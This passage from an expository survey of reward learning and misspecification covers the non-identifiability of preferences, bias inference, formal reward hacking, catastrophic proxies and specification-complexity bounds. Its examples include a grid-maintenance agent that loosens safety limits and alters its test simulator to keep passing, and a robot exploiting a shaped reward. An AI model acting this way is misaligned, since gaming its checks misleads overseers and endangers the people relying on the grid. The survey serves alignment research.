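A similar argument shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal the sign of the reward. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. If Alice wants money and plays well, her behaviour fits equally well with someone who wants to lose money and always does the opposite of what would achieve that, and this second description needs only two extra minus signs.

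Even a few bits can matter, because under a simplicity prior a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter description by about 1,000 to 1. No observation could change those odds, since both descriptions make the same predictions. Which description is shorter depends on the programming language. Many optimisation programs minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and in a language designed for them, a planner that minimises may be shorter to write than one that maximises. An observer who then interpreted the losses as rewards would get all of Alice's preferences backwards.

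Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which operations such as negating a function or running a planner need only a short program. They concede that the claims are false in some languages. For example, a language could represent the correct planner and reward by the single character 0 and give everything else a very long code. But we would have to know the correct planner and reward already to design such a language, so I don't think this is a serious gap in the argument.

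A better objection is that the degenerate pairs may be nearly the simplest but no simpler than the correct one. If Alice's brain does represent rewards and plan to obtain them, the shortest description of her behaviour might include that reward function and planner. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each has to include her whole policy and something more. We could build a similar rival to any theory in physics by combining an empty initial state with a "law" that lists every event, but few people would conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

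Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the correct pair is well above the minimum complexity. They offer this only as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. One is that human biases are complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of that effect for chocolate and for wine. This shows that the correct pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, so supporting the conjecture also requires showing that the pair needs much more information than the shortest description of the behaviour.

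The evidence that people disagree is more relevant. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. This suggests that many pairs could plausibly explain the same behaviour. If there were a thousand equally good candidates, specifying one would take about ten more bits. The conjecture remains unproven, but the case for relying on simplicity is also weak, since it requires the correct pair to be the simplest.

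Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a penalty for running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, because the planner $p_\pi$ runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would probably allow hybrids that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

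### What observers have to assume

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about someone's values or rationality that observation cannot supply. Under their theorem, designers can still use such assumptions, but they can't expect to learn them from behaviour alone. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and when they are mistaken, so a language model may pick up many of them from its training data.

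We can easily make such an assumption without noticing. We would normally find out what Alice wants by watching other hands, perhaps one where she knows Bob's cards. But if we conclude from that hand that she wants money, we are assuming that she acts sensibly when she knows the cards. We could also inspect the procedure she uses to decide. If it estimates the chance of winning and calls when the chance is above one half, she seems to want money. But we can conclude this only if we know that a quantity in her brain represents the chance of winning.

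Similarly, if people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, a system might infer that they like the product, or equally that the advertisement has made them worse at getting what they like. To call the advertisement manipulative, we need a reward function that stays the same while people's behaviour changes.

The most common assumption in practice is *noisy rationality*, which means that people usually choose the better option and are more reliable when the difference is large. For two options with rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability of choosing $a$ is

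$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_a - r_b)}},$$

where $\beta$ represents how rational the person is. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 1, they choose the better option 73 per cent of the time. Because $\beta$ is positive, the formula excludes the reversed planner $-p$ by assumption.

Even if this assumption is correct, behaviour doesn't completely determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what remains unknown in the version for sequences of actions, when the observer knows how actions lead to new states and how much people discount the future. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a *potential*. This is a function $\Phi$ of the state that changes the reward to

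$$r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ignoring discounting, this is like paying a robot 5 points to enter the kitchen and charging it 5 points to leave. Every round trip cancels out, so the best policy is the same.

The ambiguity was harmless in the old house, but it can become misspecification when the environment changes. Suppose the robot moves to a house where people carry it out of the kitchen whenever it stands in the way. It never incurs the penalty for leaving, so it can collect the 5 points repeatedly by getting in the way.

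One solution is to watch people in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments' transition matrices (the tables of how actions lead to new states) are linearly independent, the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer, even if it isn't fully identified. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective. The learned reward then transfers as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would, apart from estimation error. If the learner misjudges how random the demonstrator is, the learned reward is a rescaled version of the true one. Both kinds of error are mild because the demonstrator still acts like a noisily rational person whose reward function is similar to the true one.

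The observer may also not know what someone believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its model of the world, and which actions remain possible after the environment changes. In Alice's case, a different belief about Bob's cards was enough to reverse the reward.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

Suppose someone wants to stop smoking but accepts nine out of every ten cigarettes offered. If we assumed noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, we would infer that accepting is worth $\log 9$, or about 2.2, more than refusing. More data would only make us more confident in this inference. A theorem by Skalse and Abate, summarised in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), covers such cases. Assuming noisy rationality leads to the correct optimal policies only when people take the best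 action more often than any other. The paper also cites a proof by Hong and colleagues that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward parameters.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the related point that when the model of a person's behaviour is wrong, the method still has a well-defined reward function to find, but that function need not be the person's own. Convergence is therefore no evidence that the behaviour model was right.

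*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses how a reward model can mistake means for ends even when people choose rationally. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. The standard way of fitting a reward model assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two sequences they see. If they also consider what is likely to happen afterwards, the model gives high rewards to things that are only useful as means. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward is the long-term value of each state plus a constant.

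Their three-state example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent waits in a state with reward 0, which it leaves with probability 1/100 at each step. It then passes through a middle state with reward −1, reaches a goal with reward 20, and goes back to waiting. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the middle state is 1 instead of −1, because people choose to go there. Under the learned reward, repeating the cycle earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the middle state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the lowest average possible.

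### Learning how people choose

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour does, if the observer understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example where two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference to an observer who knows about the optimism.

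Several recent methods assume the general form of a bias and then estimate it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, and infers from their actions what they tend to leave out. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) covers the human judgements used to train reward models. Earlier methods lowered $\beta$ for every judgement made in a situation that tends to cause bias, so they also discounted people who had avoided the bias. The paper argues for adjusting $\beta$ according to each response. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers evaluators whose feedback depends on what they believe an AI system did, and derives a condition under which a known model of those beliefs removes all ambiguity about what the evaluators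 value.

These methods still need someone to choose the right form of bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer could at least detect that a user is biased. Their user repeatedly chooses among options, where option $k$ succeeds with probability $\mu_k$, and learns from the results. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability $u$, and a failure as a success with probability $v$. To this user, option $k$ appears to succeed with probability

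$$\nu_k = u\mu_k + v(1 - \mu_k).$$

An unbiased user in a world where the true success rates were $\nu_k$ would behave exactly the same way. An observer who sees only the choices has to guess which of the two users made them. In the extreme case of $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, the user perceives every result backwards and $\nu_k = 1 - \mu_k$, which is the mirror world of Everitt and colleagues.

An observer who can intervene may do better. People with confirmation bias discount bad results more heavily when they already believe in an option. Biechy and colleagues propose making an option the user believes in fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. If the user is confident enough at the start, a long enough run of failures makes the probability of misclassifying them arbitrarily small. The test does not work for a user with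 a fixed bias who never mistakes a failure for a success, because that user sees the same run of failures as an unbiased one. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

Even a successful test only distinguishes between two kinds of user the researchers specified in advance. Someone might keep choosing a failing option because they like it for its own sake, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some planner and reward would fit that explanation.

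Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans. This could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated the planning, and the lost accuracy far outweighed the benefit. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine learning with knowledge of human biases.

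Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They used 1,280 simulated robot tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with the true reward. In one test, the robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the destination. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. In a simpler task, where the demonstrator circled the wrong point, the figures were 93 per cent with the inferred reward and 96 per cent with the true one.

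The known rewards supply the normative assumption. They specify what each demonstrator wanted, so the network can learn to correct even for consistently wrong behaviour. The reward labels in these experiments came from a simulator, but for most human goals a person would have to provide them. The method also assumes that people behave in new tasks as they did in the labelled ones. Most of its failures came from gaps in the data. When the labelled states missed regions that a policy might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit.

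## How exact an objective must be before it is safe to maximise

Learned objectives still contain errors, such as the false peaks that Schwarzer and colleagues found, so designers need to know how small the errors must be for maximising to be safe. The answer depends on how they measure the difference between the proxy and the true objective. They could check whether the two ever rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, how often the two score an outcome differently, or how much information the proxy contains about the true objective.

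### Rewards that never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if some pair of policies comes out in opposite orders under them. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards under the two functions, the pair is hackable on a set of policies when the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

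A proxy and a true objective are *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy score and lower the true one. A change may raise one score and leave the other the same. The condition covers every pair of policies, including bad ones, because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through or where it will stop.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room fully or leave it alone. The proxy score can rise only by whole points, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one point, so raising the proxy score can't lower the true score. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning just the other two rooms, even though the true scores are 1 and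 2.

Ignoring differences between the rooms can also be safe or unsafe, depending on their true values. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning both of the others, but the proxy scores it lower.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5, its score is 1 under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, and its true score is 1.5. Raising the probability for the attic to 0.6 and lowering the probability for the kitchen to 0.3 increases the proxy score to 1.1 but reduces the true score to 1.4.

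Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are *equivalent* (they rank all the policies identically) or one of them is *trivial* (it gives every policy the same score).

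The reason is that a policy's score is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. We can think of these visit counts as coordinates and of a reward function as a direction in which the score increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, there is always a step that goes up along one and down along the other. For the robot, one such step was to add 0.1 to the attic and take 0.2 from the kitchen.

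Considering only good policies doesn't help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general version of the theorem that also covers the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

### A finite list of policies

The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, such as the eight combinations of rooms that the robot can clean without randomising. For such a list, every reward function has another that is non-trivial, unhackable with respect to it, and not equivalent to it, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. Skalse and colleagues stated this result without the condition on visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that it is needed.

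To find a reward function that is unhackable with respect to $R$ but not equivalent to it, we gradually change $R$ into $-R$. Every strict ranking of two policies must reverse along the way, and the policies tie just before it does. We stop at the first tie. No ranking has reversed yet, so the new function is unhackable with respect to $R$. It isn't equivalent to $R$ because it ties two policies that $R$ ranked differently.

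This fails if every pair of policies ties at the same moment, because the new function is then trivial. Suppose the robot has only one room and can clean it with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. These three policies lie on a line, so a reward function can only rank more cleaning higher, rank it lower, or rank all three policies equally. With several rooms, we can choose a gradual change that avoids the problem.

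The theorem guarantees that a safe simplification exists, but not that the designers' proxy is one. The finite case also describes a language model poorly, because training adjusts the model's probabilities in small steps, and in that setting only equivalent or trivial rewards are unhackable.

### The size of a reversal

Whether a proxy is hackable does not depend on how much true reward is lost in a reversal. Suppose the proxy gives 0.99 points for the kitchen instead of 1. If the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.699 instead of 0.5, and the kitchen with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, the proxy score rises by 0.001 and the true score falls by 0.001, so the pair is hackable. But a robot that maximised this proxy would clean all three rooms and have no regret. Conversely, a useless proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable with respect to any true reward.

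Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are perhaps best treated as aids to learning a policy rather than as specifications to optimise. They add that their conservative definitions weaken this conclusion.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. A reference policy that cleans each room half the time earns 1.5 points. Maximising the proxy that ignores the kitchen earns at least 2, so that proxy passes. Maximising the proxy that rewards only the attic may earn just 1, so it fails. This definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, though maximising a proxy that passes can still earn far less true reward than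 the best policy.

Another option is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, in which the agent has the right reward function but an inaccurate model of how its actions change the world. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most $\delta$. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that the agent in effect plans $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. The model and the world can't disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, in opposite directions, if this horizon is at most

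$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to 101 steps. A small error at each step can therefore matter a great deal to an agent that plans far ahead.

### One wrong state in four

Designers may find it more natural to ask how often the proxy is wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who can guarantee that an agent's value function $g$ agrees with the human value function $f$ in nearly all states of the world. The agent then optimises the world for $g$ with power $k$, which can grow without limit.

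An optimiser here is any process that starts from a probability distribution over states and, as $k$ grows, concentrates the probability on states where $g$ is close to its maximum. For example, the Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A value function $g$ is *$\eta$-catastrophic* if, in the limit of large $k$, the average of $f$ is at most $\eta$ for every starting distribution and every optimiser. It is *catastrophic* if the average of $f$ falls to its lowest possible value.

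Their example is a railway junction where two trains are approaching and an agent controls two switches.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two functions agree on three states out of four. If the four states start equally likely, the crash has a 25 per cent probability. A Boltzmann optimiser raises this to 31 per cent at $k=1$, 70 per cent at $k=10$ and 99 per cent at $k=50$. At the same values of $k$, the average human value falls from its initial 0.50 to 0.49, 0.26 and less than 0.01. With the correct values, the same optimiser would reach an average of 0.87 at $k=10$.

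Cross and colleagues suppose that the researchers can keep the share of states where $f$ and $g$ differ at or below some limit $\beta$. All values lie between 0 and 1. If people don't give any state the full value of 1, and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can meet the limit exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states. The proof is the same trick as in the table, which is to take the worst state and give it a value of 1. If $\beta$ is any smaller, the functions can't differ even once.

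People may be less demanding than this. If they give some states a value of 1, and use at least three different values overall, the condition becomes

$$\beta \ge \frac{|X_{f=1}| + 1}{|X|},$$

where $|X_{f=1}|$ is the number of perfect states. The proxy must now be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one, because an optimiser could otherwise settle on a perfect state. If people valued letting both trains go straight on at 1, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about two of the four states.

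A value function can be unsafe without counting as catastrophic. If the agent gave both the straight route and the crash a value of 1, its value function would not count as catastrophic, because some optimisers would always choose the straight route. But a Boltzmann optimiser that started from equal probabilities would end up crashing the trains half the time.

### Twenty switches

The condition gets much harder to meet as the number of switches grows. Twenty switches have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, configurations. If none of them is perfect, the researchers have to keep the share of errors below about one in a million, so the proxy must be right about every configuration. If 1,000 configurations are perfect, catastrophic proxies become possible only when the share of errors reaches 1,001 in 1,048,576, or about one in a thousand.

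Random testing gives much weaker guarantees. If the researchers check 10,000 random configurations and find no disagreement, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.03 per cent, which means roughly 300 configurations could still be wrong. Getting the guarantee they need would take about as much work as checking all the configurations one by one.

However, an error in one configuration matters only if the agent finds it. An agent that picks the best of n random configurations has about a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing the crash when n is a thousand, and a 61 per cent chance when n is a million. A proxy with the same share of errors can therefore be safe enough for a weak search but dangerous for a strong one.

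### Narrow spikes

Physical quantities such as speed and temperature vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. Both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The researchers test them on states drawn from some probability density, and accept the agent if

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x) - f(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and $\beta$ limits how often they find a larger one. For any $f$, however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, some catastrophic proxy passes.

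To build one, suppose the state is a single number $x$, people value it at $f(x) = x$, and the test draws states uniformly with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$. For the proxy, we copy $f$ but cap it at 0.995, a change too small for the test to count. We then add a spike of width 0.0004 that reaches 1 at $x=0$, the worst state. A similar dip elsewhere reaches 0, so that the proxy covers the full range. The spike and the dip take up less than a thousandth of the line, so the proxy passes the test even though its only maximum is at the worst state.

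Mancuso and colleagues detected spikes by assuming that values change gradually. That assumption also helps here if the world has only one dimension. Suppose neither function can be steeper than 4, so the gap between them changes by at most 8 per unit of distance. An error much larger than 0.01 would then spread over too much of the line to pass the test. The error can't exceed 0.018 anywhere, so maximising the proxy loses at most 0.036.

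This protection fails when there are many dimensions. Suppose the world is described by 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and people value a state by the largest of them, so the worst state has all 100 at zero. A proxy can equal 1 at the worst state, fall to 0, and climb back to match the true value by the time the largest number reaches a third, with a slope no steeper than 4. The region where all 100 numbers are below a third makes up less than $10^{-47}$ of the space, so random tests would almost certainly miss it. The researchers would have to set a much stricter limit on steepness or deliberately test near the worst states.

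### Whether training would produce such a proxy

Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. They call the proxy in their continuous proof unnatural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They find similar possibilities when a proxy includes everything people care about but with different weights. None of these results gives the probability that training will produce a bad proxy.

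To estimate that probability, we would need a prior over proxies. Cross and colleagues suggest a simplicity prior, since trained networks tend to compute simple functions, but point out that changing the programming language can make the probability as large or as small as you like. The railway example shows why even fixing the language might not settle it. Specifying an arbitrary configuration of 20 switches takes 20 bits, so under a simplicity prior an exception for that configuration would be about a million times less likely than no exception. But "turn every switch" is a short description, so if that is the worst configuration, the exception adds only a few bits.

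Errors also don't have to fall on the worst state. Suppose training gives a value of 1 to one configuration chosen at random, and no other configuration scores as high. A strong optimiser will choose that configuration, and its expected true value is the average over all configurations. The harm from a random error therefore depends on how good a typical state is. In the four-state example the average is 0.5, which is worse than the 0.9 available but much better than a certain crash.

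### Measuring closeness in bits

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume that most outcomes a powerful agent could bring about are nearly worthless. Under this assumption, their result covers every proxy that contains too little information about the true objective, not only specially constructed ones.

They measure that information by *mutual information*, which is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. For a true reward $r^*$ and a proxy $\hat r$,

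$$I(r^*;\hat r) = H(r^*) - H(r^* \mid \hat r),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose there are three outcomes, and fair coin tosses decide whether each is good or bad. Someone who knows nothing about them has 3 bits of uncertainty. A proxy that is right about two of the outcomes and guesses the third contains 2 bits of information. A proxy that has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each one contains only about 1.6 bits.

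If the agent builds its proxy from a fixed-length message sent by the designers, the message must contain at least $I(r^*;\hat r)$ bits. This applies to code, written instructions and sets of human judgements. For example, someone's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit.

The agent in the model knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designers must fix the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. Rewards depend only on outcomes, which is what Marklund and colleagues mean by a consequentialist objective.

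Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the objective. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and leave the world as it was. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the expected true reward when an agent that knows its environment maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the whole world, and they expect the result to be close to worthless. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines.

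Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing scores on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator to keep passing. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would probably have left the grid working. Designers could forbid this trick once they thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

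### The specification-complexity theorem

Suppose the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, and also that they are independent of which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues prove that any proxy whose maximisation reaches the threshold on average must satisfy

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\, D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right).$$

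The standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ measures how much the true reward varies when an agent pursues an unrelated goal. To calculate $p_{\text{att}}$, we take each outcome and ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The highest such probability is $p_{\text{att}}$. The last factor is a KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions,

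$$D(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

A special case in the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose one in a hundred outcomes is safe and the rest are unsafe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which, so the outcome the proxy scores highest in each group has to be suitable. If these top outcomes were chosen blindly, one in a hundred would be safe. To raise this to one in two, the designers have to provide at least $D(0.5\,\|\,0.01)$ bits per group on average.

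We can now calculate the bound. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million,

$$D(0.5\,\|\,0.01) = 0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33,$$

and multiplying by a million gives about 2.33 million bits. This is 291 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 50,000-word book stored as plain text. If the information came from choices between two answers, the designers would need at least 2.3 million of them. That is expensive, but a large company could collect them.

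### What would make the cost prohibitive

Marklund and colleagues say the designers would have to supply a "prohibitively large amount of information". The theorem gives only a lower bound, so the real requirement could be much higher than 291 kilobytes. But the theorem itself supports their claim only if some of the inputs are much more extreme.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
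|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |

Making the baseline term 10,000 times smaller increases the bound less than fourfold, because the term appears inside a logarithm. The bound rises in direct proportion as attainability falls, so large changes in the bound have to come mostly from attainability.

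Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for their coding agent. An outcome here is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is probably unattainable, so they argue that the designers would have to list millions or billions of alternatives of that size.

This argument seems to confuse the information needed to describe an outcome in full, which may be a terabyte, with the information needed to pick out a safe one. The theorem concerns only the latter. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits, however long the full description is. For the divergence to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point.

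The baseline seems unlikely to be that low, because it includes half the standard deviation. Suppose an agent with an unrelated goal has one chance in a billion of producing a perfect outcome worth 1, and otherwise produces one worth 0. The standard deviation is then about 0.00003, and the divergence is only 7 bits. The argument that the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on whether even the most attainable outcome is extremely unlikely to be available.

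### Learning about many outcomes at once

The assumption that rewards are independent matters more than any of these numbers. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other outcome, however similar. This is close to the uniform prior in the no free lunch theorems, under which no method can predict unseen labels. The designers therefore have to supply information about each outcome separately, and the theorem gives the total amount they need.

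If the true objective has a pattern, specifying it can take far less information. If the designers and the agent both know that the true reward is one of $2^{1000}$ functions, a 1,000-bit message identifies it exactly, even if there are trillions of outcomes and each is very unlikely to be attainable. Human values may not be that simple, but evidence from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that real problems usually have some structure that a learner can use.

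Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem allows for a simple kind of generalisation. They divide the outcomes into known groups, called cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The bound stays the same, except that $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the highest probability with which a capable agent could reach some outcome in a given cell.

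How much this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a cell tend to be attainable together. Suppose each cell contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million. If the outcomes are attainable independently, a capable agent can reach the cell in about one environment in a thousand, and the bound falls from 291 kilobytes to 291 bytes. If they are always attainable together, the bound doesn't fall. Marklund and colleagues think the second case is more natural, since similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem.

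The argument works for narrow cells, but people also generalise over very broad categories, such as outcomes in which the trains don't crash. If a capable agent could reach even one such cell in half of all environments, the bound would be less than 5 bits. Safety might still need far more information, but the theorem would no longer show that it does.

The independence assumption also excludes the obvious instruction to leave the world roughly as it is. In the model, the agent has no reason to expect outcomes that resemble the present to be better than any others. Yet the contemporary value is high because a robot that lies on the floor leaves things as they are. An agent might well find a way to exploit this instruction too, but the theorem doesn't show that the instruction would fail.

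These assumptions limit how far the result applies to training. The theorem covers any way of constructing the proxy, but only if human preferences over outcomes are as patternless as it assumes. The same condition applies to Marklund and colleagues' claim that their results hold for any objective that current industrial methods produce. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, and they prove separately that a less capable agent can gain from even a very uninformative proxy. They also observe that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which may not be explicitly maximising any objective when people use it.

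### Incomplete specifications of harm

An argument from 2025 uses mutual information to reach a broader conclusion, that nobody can completely specify what counts as harm. If harm depends on facts outside the specification, knowing the specification leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful, so $I(\text{harm};\text{specification}) < H(\text{harm})$. Given that premise, the inequality follows immediately from the definition of mutual information.

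But the inequality doesn't show how much is missing or whether it matters. A specification is incomplete whether it leaves out one bit in a billion or nearly everything. The cleaning robot's proxy was incomplete because it left out the kitchen, yet it was unhackable as long as the robot couldn't randomise. Marklund and colleagues' theorem needs stronger assumptions, but it connects the missing information to a loss of true value.

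## Four ways a measure and a goal come apart under selection

Cross and colleagues built their most dangerous proxies by hand, so their results don't settle how ordinary measures go wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms. In their basic model, a regulator can't observe the goal $G$, so it admits only states whose measured score $M$ reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects can arise from this selection alone. Causal effects arise when the regulator acts on the system, and adversarial effects arise when somebody else does.

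### Luck in the top score

A *regressional* Goodhart effect occurs because a high score is partly luck. The model is

$$M = G + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise, independent of $G$. Suppose a publisher scores manuscripts, and both their quality and the noise have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a manuscript scores 2, how good is it likely to be? Quality and noise have the same distribution and add up to 2, so by symmetry each averages 1. In general,

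$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m,$$

which is $m/2$ when the variances are equal.

The score therefore overstates the quality of a promising manuscript by a factor of two. But expected quality still rises with the score, so the publisher's best choice is the top-scoring manuscript. With ten manuscripts, the top scorer has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. A random choice would have an average quality of 0, and a perfect judge's choice would average 1.54. With a hundred manuscripts, average quality rises to 1.77 for the top scorer and 2.51 for the perfect judge's choice, so more selection increases both the quality of the chosen manuscript and the regret, which is the gap between the two.

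Decision analysts call this overstatement the *optimiser's curse*, a term from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even when each option's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is too high on average. If three options are all truly worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

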